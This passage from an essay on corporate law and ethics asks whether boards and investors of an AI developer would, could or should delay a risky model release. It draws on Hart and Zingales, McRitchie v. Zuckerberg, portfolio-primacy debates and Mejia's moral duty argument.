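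Most people own shares through funds, so whoever votes those shares needs to know their preferences. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, ask investors how they would vote, or advertise a fixed policy. Vanguard, for instance, could offer an index fund that supports any proposal to cut carbon emissions for less than $100 a ton. An equivalent fund for AI would need a price for each percentage point of catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure that risk the way they can measure tons of carbon.

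Hart and Zingales would limit votes to matters where the company can do something its shareholders cannot easily do themselves. The release date of a powerful AI model clearly qualifies. But American rules have let companies exclude shareholder proposals about their "ordinary business", which is how Walmart avoided a vote on high-capacity gun magazines. A release date could easily count as ordinary business. Votes on shareholder proposals are also usually advisory, and some founders have enough votes to defeat any proposal.

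### When a rival would do the harm anyway

Hart and Zingales model a single company for most of their 2017 paper. When they add more companies, they find that competition does not always discourage good behaviour. If rivals push the price down far enough, the dirty action earns little, so the owners give up little by refusing it.

Hart and Zingales could not settle the case of two companies that sell the same product. If one produces cleanly and its costs rise, it may lose the whole market to a dirty rival that does a lot of damage. If it pollutes, it makes money and may do less damage than the rival would have. They left a full analysis for later work and asked whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do in your absence.

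A rival could reduce the benefit of an AI developer's delay. In the invented case, if a rival used the delay to move ahead, the delay might cut the chance of disaster by only 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.1. The expected benefit would then fall to $20 billion, and under the 2017 rule a shareholder would need a lambda above 0.5 to support the delay. If the rival were more reckless, the delay could even increase the danger, in which case a shareholder who cared only about consequences should vote against it. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that a mission at one or two AI companies will do society little good, because companies without one will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the others give up.

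A shareholder who cares about their own part in the harm might still vote for the delay, just as some people would refuse to make a weapon that others will make anyway. The 2017 paper allows for this motive because it emphasizes responsibility, but the 2022 papers exclude it because the people in them judge a decision by its effect on others. Investors in the 2022 papers vote at every company they own, so a majority who care about the harm could also restrain the rival, if the rival has shareholders who can outvote its managers.

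### What investors will give up

The argument depends on shareholders being willing to accept lower returns to spare other people harm. Broccardo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people gave up money to benefit others. They also cite field studies by Riedl and Smeets and by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, the latter on members of a Dutch pension fund. Both studies found that investors preferred socially responsible investment even when it meant lower expected returns. Pension savers are more like the ordinary people Hart and Zingales have in mind than laboratory volunteers are, and their retirement income depends on the choice.

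Other research suggests that people care less when they can avoid the question. Hart and Zingales cite a study in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. This supports the authors' view that responsibility matters, but it also suggests that some investors would choose a fund that never asks them about harm. The authors reply that somebody must still make the decision, and that a person who buys an index fund cannot avoid companies that face such choices.

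Votes at company meetings provide weaker evidence. Hart and Zingales report that in 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders supported a proposal about plastic pollution, and 64% of ExxonMobil's supported one about its lobbying on climate change. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in 2021. But the DuPont and ExxonMobil proposals mainly asked for information, which costs a company little to provide. Fund managers also cast many of the votes. Most of the largest managers say they vote for long-term value, so they may have supported the proposals for financial reasons.

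Together, the studies make it likely that many investors have a lambda above zero. They do not show how high it is, and none of them tested whether investors would give up returns for a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. Someone who would accept a lower pension to reduce pollution they can see might not accept one to reduce a risk they doubt exists.

### Conflicting consciences and managers' excuses

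Shareholders may have strong moral views that conflict. Hart and Zingales discuss Danco, the American distributor of an abortion pill. Some owners of such a company would see wider access to the pill as a great benefit and others as a grave wrong. AI could divide shareholders similarly. One might want a delay to prevent a catastrophe, while another might think the delay would cause deaths by postponing medical advances.

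Friedman complained that sacrificing profit taxes unwilling owners. Hart and Zingales reply that no choice is neutral, because maximizing profit makes owners who object to the resulting harm worse off. Critics can also appeal to Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of voting among three or more options can meet a few basic standards of fairness and consistency in every case. Hart and Zingales answer that countries hold elections anyway, and Zingales adds in the 2019 slides that the difficulty of combining preferences is a poor reason to give them no weight. In 2017, however, Hart and Zingales conceded that maximizing market value might be the best practical rule if shareholders' social preferences differ enough.

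The other worry is that executives could use ethics as an excuse for serving themselves. Hart and Zingales consider this worry legitimate and propose shareholder votes as the answer. American legal principles already allow executives to consider ethics but do not require them to follow shareholders' ethical views, so executives can act on their own values instead. A vote would replace the executives' preferences with those of the shareholders, since companies choose executives for their business skill rather than their moral judgement.

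Managers would still influence the vote, however, because shareholders rely on them for the facts. Broccardo and colleagues accept that companies are likely to know more than investors about the costs and benefits, and that managers' interests may differ from shareholders'. An AI developer's executives would supply the estimate of what a delay would cost and much of the evidence about the risk. In the invented case, if they reported that the delay would cut the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, even the most conscientious shareholder would have no reason to vote for it.

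## The view that directors serve one company, not its owners' portfolios

A board that wanted to slow its company down for the sake of other companies or strangers would first ask its lawyers whether the law allows it. American company law starts from the single-firm model, under which directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, had taken this so much for granted that none had said it openly. Then James McRitchie, an investor known for filing shareholder proposals, sued Meta's directors with the support of The Shareholder Commons, as Ervine (2024) reported in *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific*. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, on April 30, 2024.

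### The case against Meta's directors

McRitchie began with the standard wording that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". He argued that prudent stockholders diversify, so directors must serve them as diversified investors. A diversified investor's returns follow the economy over time, so in his view directors must run the company in whatever way is best for the economy as a whole. If Delaware law did not already require this, he wanted the court to change the law, starting with companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

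Meta's ownership fit McRitchie's argument. Institutions held 75% of its publicly traded shares in June 2023, according to the complaint that Laster summarizes. But Zuckerberg owned about $67.6 billion in Meta stock, and company guidelines required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of it. McRitchie called Zuckerberg and these directors concentrated investors, who gain when Meta beats the market even if that hurts the market as a whole, and argued that this gave them a conflict of interest.

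A conflict of interest would change how a court reviews directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court normally will not ask whether a decision was wise if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves and acted in good faith. Directors with a conflict can lose that protection and have to prove that the decision was entirely fair. On McRitchie's theory, Meta's directors would have had to prove that their decisions did not harm the economy, unless they first swapped their Meta shares for diversified portfolios.

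The complaint relied on press reports about leaked company documents. After engagement fell, Facebook changed its algorithm to favour reshared posts. Staff wrote in internal memos that engagement rose but the site became "an angrier place", and Zuckerberg refused fixes that would have reduced engagement. According to other reports, the company did too little to stop human traffickers and vaccine misinformation. At the 2022 annual meeting, the board opposed four shareholder proposals about harms like these, including one for a report on how Meta's practices threatened diversified shareholders' returns. The board cited $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie compared this with the $44 billion that Meta spent in 2021 on buying back its own shares, which pays cash to the sellers and gives each remaining shareholder a larger percentage of the company.

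The comparison suggests that Meta could have afforded more safety. It does not suggest that more safety would have raised other companies' profits by enough to cover the cost. In a post about the case on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Gordon called the effect on the rest of a portfolio "far from clear". He suspected that someone who owned only Meta shares might feel more responsible for the company's conduct than a diversified investor would.

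The court never had to settle the facts, because at this stage of a case a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meta's directors also admitted that they ran the company for its own benefit, and argued that the law required them to.

### Why the court refused

No earlier Delaware decision stated the single-firm model, but Laster found many that make sense only if it is the rule. One is *Revlon* (1986), which concerned a cosmetics company that had given its shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. When two bidders competed for the company, the board favoured the one that promised to support the value of the notes. Many noteholders were probably still shareholders, so the promise helped shareholders too. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless held that the directors had breached their duty, which by then was to get the best price for the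 shares. Laster reasoned that if the directors could not favour their shareholders as holders of Revlon's own notes, they could not favour them as owners of other companies either.

Other takeover cases also support this view. Courts ask whether the target's shareholders got enough for their shares. But a diversified fund often owns both the buyer and the target. If it has 1% of each and the buyer pays an extra $1 billion, the fund gains $10 million on the target and loses $10 million on the buyer. Courts that thought directors served such investors would ignore the price and ask whether the merger made the two companies more valuable together. Courts also treat a director's large shareholding as a reason for trust, because it gives the director a motive to make the shares valuable.

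The rule goes back to at least 1832, when a New York court held that directors of a coal company could be liable for speculating with its money. Shareholders entrust a company with capital, and the directors' job is to make that capital grow. As Laster put it, shareholders "do not entrust their hopes and dreams to the corporation". This reasoning counts against a legal duty based on shareholder welfare as much as against one based on portfolios, because the moral concerns that Hart and Zingales describe are not part of that capital either.

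McRitchie's best argument was that the single-firm model rewards directors for creating externalities. Laster called this a serious concern but doubted the remedy, because courts would have to judge whether a company's decisions had harmed an entire economy, and directors would have to make the same judgement beforehand. McRitchie had cited the law professor Richard Booth, but Booth opposed the idea in 1998. He pointed out that many portfolios with different goals hold the same company's shares, so directors would not know which to favour. Investors in a fund full of chipmakers and investors in a fund full of banks could want opposite things from an AI developer.

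A duty to portfolios could also hurt the public. Laster quotes a second article by Kahan and Rock on what they call its "dark side". Directors who served the portfolio might have to make their companies compete less, as with the two airlines.

Directors can take harm to others into account under the single-firm model. Laster wrote that they "can and should" consider effects on society and the economy when these bear on the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

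### Charters, statutes and moving to another state

Founders who prefer a duty to portfolios can already write one into the company's charter, and Laster drafted three versions. The charter could limit the company to businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not profit at the economy's expense. It could restrict the directors' powers to promoting those investors' welfare. Or it could state that directors owe their duties to stockholders as diversified investors. Laster argued that if investors value the promise, the company will be able to raise money more cheaply.

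Such a charter clause is more useful to a new company than to Meta's investors. Amending a Delaware charter normally takes a board proposal and then a shareholder vote, and Zuckerberg controls that vote at Meta. The diversified investors who might want the clause cannot adopt it without his support.

Laster thought statutes outside corporate law were the right way to deal with externalities. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business, and directors who knowingly break the law are disloyal even if the company earns more than it pays in fines. Another case against Meta's leaders shows how much this rule matters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*, shareholders accused them of ignoring warnings about the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They wanted the defendants to repay the company $8 billion.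 The case went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify (DLA Piper, 2025). If a statute required developers to test powerful AI models before release, shareholders could bring a similar case against directors who knowingly skipped the tests.

Legislators may fail to pass such statutes, and companies can lobby against them. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2012 and 2015 that regulation was the right way to deal with externalities. By 2021, as Laster acknowledges, Strine was more sympathetic to people who wanted to reform corporate law itself, because he thought corporate power had made outside regulation less effective.

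Laster's remaining reason was that Delaware is only one of fifty states, so companies that objected could leave if it tried to regulate externalities for the whole country. Leaving has since become easier. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), minority shareholders challenged the conversion of TripAdvisor and its parent into Nevada companies, arguing that Nevada's more permissive law would protect the controlling shareholder and the directors from lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to the move, according to Morris James.

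Delaware law has also become more favorable to directors. Senate Bill 21, passed in March 2025, gave them clearer ways to protect deals in which they have a personal interest, and narrowed shareholders' access to company records. The state's supreme court upheld it in February 2026, according to Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review*. Texas went further in May 2025 by allowing listed companies to set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of stock. Nevada's statute lets directors consider the national economy and the interests of society, but does not require them to.

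McRitchie appears not to have appealed, and none of these changes gives shareholders the duty he asked for.

### Kahan and Rock on trade-offs between companies

Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, look at the same problem from the investors' side. They doubt that universal owners will get any company to make a large sacrifice for the rest of the portfolio. One reason, which Condon's oil example illustrated, is that competitors may take over the business the company gives up. Frederick Alexander of The Shareholder Commons offers a partial answer. Other universal owners hold the same competitors, so an investor who persuades one company to behave well will not fall behind those owners. But this protects only the investor's relative position, since all universal owners would lose if a reckless rival caused a disaster.

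The law is another obstacle, and it grows as the investors become more successful. If several of them together pushed a company into decisions that reduced its value, they would be working against its directors' duty and could face liability themselves. Large asset managers also owe a duty to the clients in each of their many funds. Forcing an oil company to pump less might help clients in a broad index fund but hurt clients in an energy fund.

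Kahan and Rock therefore expect investors to act separately and to present every request as good for the company that receives it, as the investors in Condon's study usually did. This can work for small requests. An AI developer may well benefit from publishing its safety tests, so investors can honestly make that argument. They would find it much harder to argue that a developer benefits from giving up $10 billion and its lead over competitors.

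Kahan and Rock accept that Gordon's form of stewardship is easier, because investors mostly react to other people's proposals, for example by siding with a bank's managers against an activist. In AI, investors could similarly support a cautious developer's board against shareholders who want faster releases. This would not slow down a developer whose board already wants to release quickly.

### Gordon's reply

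Gordon agrees that nobody can compel directors to serve diversified investors. In his reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he objects only to the ruling's broad language, because he thinks the business judgment rule protects directors who choose to consider those investors' interests.

Gordon's main evidence is how courts treat controlling shareholders. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), the oil company Sinclair made a subsidiary pay out virtually all its profits as dividends. Sinclair wanted to invest the money elsewhere, and the subsidiary lost the chance to expand outside Venezuela. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because every share received the same dividend. The subsidiary's directors had served their largest owner's other investments at the subsidiary's expense. Gordon asks why directors may not do the same for a majority of diversified owners.

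The comparison is imperfect because Sinclair's minority shareholders at least got their dividends, whereas someone who owned only Meta shares would get nothing from a sacrifice Meta made for other companies.

Gordon had given a closer example in his 2023 response to Kahan and Rock. In it, an activist fund wins control of a chemical company's board with the votes of institutional investors, and the new directors replace a lawful but dirty plant with a cleaner, less profitable one. He believes a lawsuit by the other shareholders would fail. In his view, the proper check on these directors is the next election, when shareholders can remove them if they have given up too much profit.

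Gordon and Laster disagree more about what directors should aim for than about what would happen in court. Laster separates the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should aim for, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards. Directors must aim at the company's long-term value and may consider other interests only as a means to it. But under the business judgment rule, a court will seldom question their view of what serves that value.

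Gordon's position would face a real test only if directors announced that a decision would leave the company worth less even in the long run, and that they had made it to benefit shareholders' other holdings. Laster noted that if McRitchie had been right about the law, Meta's directors might have acted in bad faith by pursuing the wrong objective, and the charter clause that shields them from damages would not have applied. By the same reasoning, directors who openly put portfolios first could be liable for damages.

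### What a board may do about a risky model

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, is worth $1 trillion. A disaster would destroy the developer and cost other listed companies $8 trillion. Whether the board should delay depends on how much early release adds to the chance of disaster and on whose losses the board counts.

| Added chance of disaster | Expected loss to the developer | Expected loss to all listed companies | Best for the developer | Best for a fund that owns the same share of every company |
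| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $180 billion | Delay | Delay |
| 1 in 300 | $3.3 billion | $30 billion | Release | Delay |
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Release | Release |

On either Laster's view or Gordon's, the board can delay at one in 50 because the delay is good for the developer itself. Gordon similarly argues that a board may act now on climate change to prevent a catastrophe that would overwhelm its own company, and that Delaware law does not tie directors to a fixed time horizon.

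The two views differ when the probability is one in 300. Gordon would let the board delay for the sake of its diversified shareholders. Laster would require a reason connected to the developer's own value, but the board could probably find one that it honestly believed, such as lawsuits over smaller failures, lost customers or the stricter regulation that an accident might bring, all of which the table leaves out. The probability is also a guess, and a court would be unlikely to replace the board's guess with its own.

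A board can therefore usually delay a release if it explains the decision in terms of the company's future, but it is just as free to release the model. At one in 300, the release would leave shareholders' portfolios $20 billion worse off on average, and after *McRitchie* that loss alone would give them no claim against the directors.

The board has less freedom if the developer is for sale. Under *Revlon*, directors who have decided to sell a company for cash must seek the highest price, so they could not accept less from a buyer who would be more careful with the models. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. If one shareholder controls the vote, as at Meta, directors who delay a model against that shareholder's wishes can lose their seats even if a court would have upheld the decision.

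## The moral objection to resting restraint on investors' interests

The law leaves most boards free to delay or release a dangerous model. Both of the main arguments for delay start with what shareholders care about, either their portfolios or their moral values. On a third view, the argument should not start with shareholders, because a company owes it to the people it could seriously endanger not to do so, whatever its owners would gain or lose.

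Some supporters of universal ownership deliberately leave morality out. "The case for engagement over indifference is not moral; it is arithmetic," according to the website Universal Asset Owners. People who disagree about ethics may still agree on a calculation, but this one measures effects on investors and leaves out most of the people a reckless AI release could kill.

### What a company owes the people it endangers

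Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, accepts that managers are the shareholders' agents but denies that they therefore owe other people very little. Some obligations, such as the duty to help people in need, let each person choose when and how to meet them. Shareholders have different incomes and favour different causes, so managers should usually leave charity to them. But shareholders who ran the company themselves would have no choice about obeying other obligations, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person. Hiring a manager does not free them from these obligations, because an agent may not do for someone else what that person may not do.

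Mejia's example is Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador. Villagers reported that their crops were destroyed and fish disappeared from the lakes and rivers, and many communities drank water with high levels of carcinogens. Denis Arnold, the business ethicist whose account Mejia uses, thought Texaco had nevertheless obeyed the law, kept its contracts and avoided deception and coercion. Mejia argues that no moral shareholder would feel entitled to a profit made this way, so the managers had no right to pursue it either.

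The duty must allow some harm. Mejia accepts that it can be permissible for a company to put a rival out of business by making a better product, or to close a plant and move it elsewhere. Risk makes the duty harder to define, because almost every useful product has some chance of killing someone. A plausible version is that a company must not expose people to a serious risk that it could not justify to them. Part of the justification might be that an AI model would help cure their diseases, but the owners' profit would not count.

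Mejia thinks that once managers have identified a strict duty, it will be clear how to fulfil it. That seems too optimistic in the case of AI. Because the moral view establishes whose safety directors should consider but not how much risk is acceptable, two directors could agree completely about what they owe the public and still disagree about whether a one-in-500 chance of disaster is too high.

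### Four arguments against relying on investors

The simplest complaint is that investors' losses are the wrong kind of reason for restraint:

1. If a release would wrong the people it endangers, the main reason against it is what could happen to them.
2. Portfolio primacy counts their deaths only to the extent that the deaths reduce the value of investments.
3. Therefore portfolio primacy gives the wrong kind of reason against the release, even when it leads to the right decision.

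Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price because honesty is good for business. The customers get fair treatment, but the shopkeeper's motive is profit rather than what he owes them. The objection is stronger when lives are at stake. If a fund manager told a bereaved family that a release had been wrong because it cost the fund $60 million, the family would think the manager had missed the main reason it was wrong.

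Investors' interests can also change while the danger stays the same, which is the basis of the contingency argument:

1. A company's duty not to endanger people does not disappear because its owners would profit from endangering them.
2. Investors' financial reason for restraint does disappear if their portfolios would gain.
3. Therefore the duty cannot rest on that financial reason, and a company that followed only investors' interests would sometimes violate it.

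Investors' reason for restraint can easily disappear while the harm remains. In Condon's oil example, BlackRock no longer has a reason to cut emissions if the cuts cost the two oil companies too much, though climate change harms people just as much. The more familiar claim that good conduct is profitable for the company itself is no more secure. Schifeling (2024), in *The Business Case for Sustainability*, writes that full validation of that claim "remains stubbornly out of reach".

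The wealth-weighting argument concerns whose losses count:

1. Everyone whom a release endangers has an equal claim to safety.
2. In a portfolio, harm to people counts only through its effect on the companies in it, and at company meetings people usually have votes in proportion to their shares.
3. Therefore a decision based on investors' interests gives too little weight to people who own and spend little, and to people who are not yet born.

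*ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a paper on the political power of large fund managers, similarly argues that policy in a democracy follows the median voter, while policy made by fund managers moves towards the wishes of whoever owns the median dollar. Future people also lose out because discounting at a rate like Condon's gives almost no weight to damage a century from now. Elections don't solve this, since neither future people nor foreigners can vote. But a legislature can protect them without first showing that doing so would raise share prices.

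Finally, there is the question of consent:

1. People can accept a risk to themselves, but they cannot accept it on behalf of strangers.
2. If restraint depends on investors' interests, investors in effect decide whether the risk to everyone is worth taking.
3. Therefore investors' willingness to take the risk does not make it permissible to impose it on everyone else.

*ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* argues that the millions of ordinary people who choose to leave their savings with BlackRock or Vanguard do not necessarily endorse what these firms do, because index investors mostly pay no attention to how managers vote their shares and have few other managers to choose from. It compares the claim that they consent by staying invested to the old idea that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government. Even if investors did consent, people without savings would still have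 no say. Letting investors vote directly, as Hart and Zingales would like, would not solve the problem, because power would pass from a small group of unelected experts to a larger group in which the rich have the most votes.

The consent argument has much less force against investors who stop a release, because nobody needs other people's permission to avoid endangering them. People who hoped to benefit from the model could complain about the delay, but a company does not usually wrong its future customers by postponing a product. The paper also accepts that when regulation is necessary, fund managers' rules are better than none. It objects to who holds the power, and one can agree with that objection and still be glad that someone used the power well.

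### The same release under two kinds of owners

*ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* contrasts two investors in American home improvement chains. Una owns shares in both Home Depot and Lowe's, while Constance owns shares only in Home Depot. Constance wants Home Depot to take customers from Lowe's, but Una gains nothing if it does. Both want as much profit as possible, and they disagree only because they own different shares.

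Suppose again that an AI developer would gain $10 billion from an early release, at the risk of a disaster that would cost other listed companies $8 trillion. The release adds a one in 500 chance of the disaster, which would also kill 100,000 people, so the expected loss is 200 deaths and $16 billion. In one version of the case, the developer's owners are like Una and also own every other listed company. In the other, they are like Constance and own only the developer.

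| Average result of early release | Owners like Una | Owners like Constance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain on the developer | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Owners' loss on other companies | $16 billion | none |
| Net result for the developer's owners | −$6 billion | +$10 billion |
| Loss to other investors | none | $16 billion |
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |

Una has a financial reason to oppose the release, while Constance has one to support it. But the people in danger face the same risk in both versions and could make the same complaint. Investors as a group also lose $6 billion either way, and the ownership pattern changes only which of them bear the loss.

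The risk of death is no easier to justify to the people who face it under one owner than under the other. The release is arguably somewhat worse under Constance, because she keeps the profit while other investors pay for the damage, which gives them a grievance of their own. The difference might also affect how much we blame each owner, since Constance would be acting out of greed and Una out of foolishness.

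Una's portfolio may also give her no reason to protect the people at risk. Suppose the disaster would still kill 100,000 people, but in a poor country with few listed companies, so the loss to other companies is only $1 trillion. Una's average loss on those companies falls to $2 billion, and she now gains $8 billion from the release. If the portfolio were the only reason for restraint, a universal owner would have no objection to endangering these people.

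### Using a motive without treating it as a justification

A defender of portfolio primacy can accept all this and reply that the theory was meant to stop companies from endangering people, not to explain why doing so is wrong. Governments similarly fine polluters to reduce pollution, although nobody thinks the fine is what makes pollution wrong. A person who avoids cancer as a result has no reason to care about the factory owners' motives.

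I think this is a good answer to the complaint about the wrong kind of reason, at least when that complaint is an objection to using financial arguments, but it does not answer the contingency argument. A legislature can raise a fine that is too low to deter the harm, but nobody sets the portfolio's losses to match the harm. The two match only when the victims' losses happen to reach companies the investor owns.

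People also care about a company's motives, even when those motives change nothing else. *Corporate Intent* (Landier, Sastry and Thesmar, 2026) asked 1,399 Americans how much they would pay for shares in invented companies. Each share paid one guaranteed dividend, and participants knew how much the company polluted compared with its industry. When a company polluted less than the industry standard, participants would pay about 7 cents more per share, or 3% of its cash value, if the chief executive expressed concern for the environment. They would pay less if the chief executive said the only aim was profit. Neither statement affected the dividend or the pollution.

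Participants with a stronger attachment to moral rules reacted more strongly. However, when the chief executive claimed to want both profit and a cleaner environment, people paid about as much as they did when the stated motive was purely environmental. They objected to profit only when it was the sole reason given. An AI developer's investors might similarly accept a financial argument for delay more readily if it came with a moral one.

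### Whether financial arguments weaken moral ones

That suggests using both arguments, since one may succeed where the other fails. Suppose the moral argument alone would persuade 60% of boards to delay, and the financial argument alone would persuade 50%. If the two worked independently, together they would persuade 80%. But if hearing the financial argument made boards less responsive to the moral one, so that it persuaded only 20%, the two together would persuade 60%, no more than the moral argument alone.

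The two arguments are not fully independent, because both depend on the chance of disaster. A director who thinks that chance is close to zero will reject both. Different moral reasons can still reinforce each other, since people can oppose a release together without agreeing on why it is wrong. Niszczota, Białek and Conway (2022), in *Deontological and Utilitarian Responses to Sacrificial Dilemmas Predict Disapproval of Sin Stocks*, studied 337 people's attitudes to investing in companies that cause social harm, such as tobacco firms. Disapproval was stronger among people more inclined to reject harmful acts, and also among those more inclined to seek the best overall outcome.

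Researchers have tested whether financial arguments crowd out moral ones, with mixed results. INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability* describes an experiment with 210 professionals, mostly in Britain. One group watched videos and read arguments that sustainability is good for business, another saw arguments about companies' responsibility to society, and a control group saw neither. The business arguments did not make people more willing to support profitable green investments. When an investment would cost money without improving the company's reputation, people who had seen the business arguments were less willing to approve it than the other two groups.

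A much larger experiment points the other way. For *Investing with Brain or Heart?* (2016), Døskeland and Pedersen worked with a Norwegian online bank that was introducing ethical labels for its funds. They sent about 140,000 customers one of two newsletters. One presented responsible investment as financially attractive, and the other presented it as a way to contribute to a just and sustainable economy. Over the next month, 1.36% of those who got the financial message bought a fund with a green label, compared with 1.12% of those who got the moral message. Of 50,000 customers who got neither, 0.95% bought one, though the researchers did not choose this group entirely at random.

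The Norwegian study is more realistic, because customers were investing their own money and did not know they were in an experiment. But the bank told them they could do good without giving up returns, whereas the British result concerned investments where people had to choose between the two. Together, the studies suggest that financial arguments help when money and morality favor the same choice and may do damage when they conflict. A delay that costs a developer $10 billion creates such a conflict for the developer, even if a universal owner profits from it. Neither experiment tested an argument about the whole portfolio, so we can't be sure that such an argument would have the same effect as an ordinary business case.

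Moral arguments may work better inside companies than employees expect. In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) found that employees had more influence on managers when they raised social issues in moral rather than economic language. This was true when the moral appeal fitted the company's values, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer worked. The appeal seemed to work by making managers anticipate guilt. A developer founded to make AI safe should be a promising place to try moral arguments.

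### Shareholders' consciences as a source of duty

Hart and Zingales can reply that their theory already includes morality, and it does avoid much of the complaint that restraint rests on the wrong kind of reason. In their 2017 model, shareholders consider the damage when they vote, but Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders neither suffer from it afterwards nor enjoy a warm glow from having prevented it. Shareholders vote against the harm, as a moral person would, because of what it does to other people.

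Mejia points out that for Hart and Zingales, what managers should do still depends on what shareholders actually want. If all shareholders were indifferent to strangers, managers would have no reason to protect strangers at the expense of profit. Mejia's alternative is to ask what shareholders would want if they did what morality requires. This makes the duty secure, but shareholders' actual wishes then play no part in justifying it. Shareholders can also replace a board that acts on what they should want, and Mejia's proposal, which deliberately sets aside what the law requires, gives a conscientious board no protection from them.

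Surveys show that real shareholders have moral concerns, but these do not reliably match the size of the harm. Iliewa, Kempf and Spalt (2025), in *Corporate Actions as Moral Issues*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to judge ten legal corporate actions that were equally valuable to shareholders. More than 85% opposed layoffs, even for large and certain gains. Those who objected strongly to an action were also more likely to give real money to a related charity. But people objected more to layoffs and higher pay for chief executives than to the use of fossil fuels, and they minded layoffs less when the workers were socially or geographically distant. Distance mattered much less to people who extend equal concern to everyone. Many of the people an AI disaster might kill would be distant from the shareholders, some of them in time as well.

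In an earlier version of the survey, with 3,000 people, Kempf and Spalt (2024) found that support for the moral choice also fell as its cost to the respondent rose, by 3.3 percentage points for every additional $100. If support kept falling at that rate, a personal cost of $1,000 would reduce it by 33 points. Even a strict duty may require only so much of a person, but one would expect the limit to depend on how many people are in danger and how badly they could be hurt.

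*Understanding the Motivations for Socially Responsible Investing* (2021) reports that, in an investment game with more than 3,000 clients of financial institutions, those who first had a chance to give to charity were less likely to invest responsibly. This makes sense if they saw responsible investment as another form of giving and felt they had done their share. In Mejia's terms, they would then have been treating it as a duty that leaves people a choice. But donating to a food bank can't make up for endangering strangers, so a company that relied on its shareholders' generosity would be relying on a weaker motive than the duty not to endanger people requires.

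### What a fund manager is free to say

Even someone who accepts the moral view might use portfolio arguments, because a fund manager can act on them without breaching the duty to clients. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* argues that fund managers who press companies to reduce risks to the whole economy are fulfilling that duty, because their clients are invested across the whole economy. But under the same duty, managers would also welcome weaker competition and lower wages when these raise total profits, so they cannot follow it and consistently serve the public.

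Mejia's distinction limits what the duty to clients can excuse. That duty is a good reason for a fund manager not to give clients' money to charity, but a poor reason to help a company endanger people, because the clients would have no right to do that themselves. The fund manager's position is less clear than the developer's, however, since a fund that owns 1% of a company and votes with the majority has done much less than the people who release the model. Mejia writes about company managers and does not say how far the duty not to endanger people applies to an investor with a small stake.

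Financial language may also hide what people think. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) reported research by Scott Sonenshein, one of Mayer's co-authors, which found that employees who raise social issues at work tend to stress the economics and play down the morals, especially when speaking to someone of higher status. Fund managers have stronger reasons to do the same, because a moral argument could lead clients to complain. The financial argument works as long as restraint benefits the portfolio, but if the developer shows that the release would make the fund's clients richer, a manager who has used no other argument will have no objection left.

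## How much of a catastrophe an investment portfolio counts

A fund manager who argues only from returns can object to a company doing serious harm to the public only when that harm loses the portfolio money, and often it does not. Suppose a company gains $20 billion from an action that costs everyone else $40 billion, of which $15 billion falls on other listed companies. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company gains $200 million on the first company and loses $150 million on the rest, so it comes out $50 million ahead while society as a whole loses $20 billion.

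The other $25 billion falls on households, governments and private businesses, so the fund bears none of it. The fund would lose money only if more than half of the $40 billion fell on listed companies, which depends on the kind of disaster.

### What index funds miss about climate change

Tallarita measured the gap for climate change using BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Together they held $1.4 trillion, less than 3% of it in companies from India, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Western companies also do business in these regions, so Tallarita traced where the funds' companies earned their revenues, and the figure rose to 8%. These regions produce 15% of the world's output and have 52% of its people.

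Climate change would do some of its worst damage in places such as Brazil, Africa and India, where one estimate that Tallarita cites has productivity falling by up to 60% by 2200. The same estimate has productivity doubling in Alaska and northern Canada. Tallarita combined the funds' revenues by country with estimates of climate damage in each country. He found that the funds would bear less than half the damage they would if their revenues were spread across countries in proportion to economic output.

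Even that overstates how much of the damage affects a portfolio, because it assumes that companies bear the full cost of climate change in the places where they operate. Small farmers grow 90% of the rice, wheat, cocoa and cotton in Nigeria, and no stock index includes their farms. In poor countries, much of the damage will be deaths. Large companies can also protect themselves in ways that do nothing for their neighbours, for example by moving an office away from the coast. Similarly, if an AI developer gave large companies early access to defences against a new hacking tool, it would protect most of an index portfolio but leave small firms and households exposed.

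The other large gap comes from discounting. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and can help prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. Its share of the benefit would be $10 billion. At a discount rate of 2%, which most experts find acceptable for climate policy, the fund would pay about $809 million for this in 2023. At 7%, which is closer to the return investors expect from shares, it would pay at most $2 million. Tallarita acknowledges that the rate the stock market applies to climate benefits is hard to measure and could be lower than 7%, but thinks it is probably much closer to 7% than to 2%.

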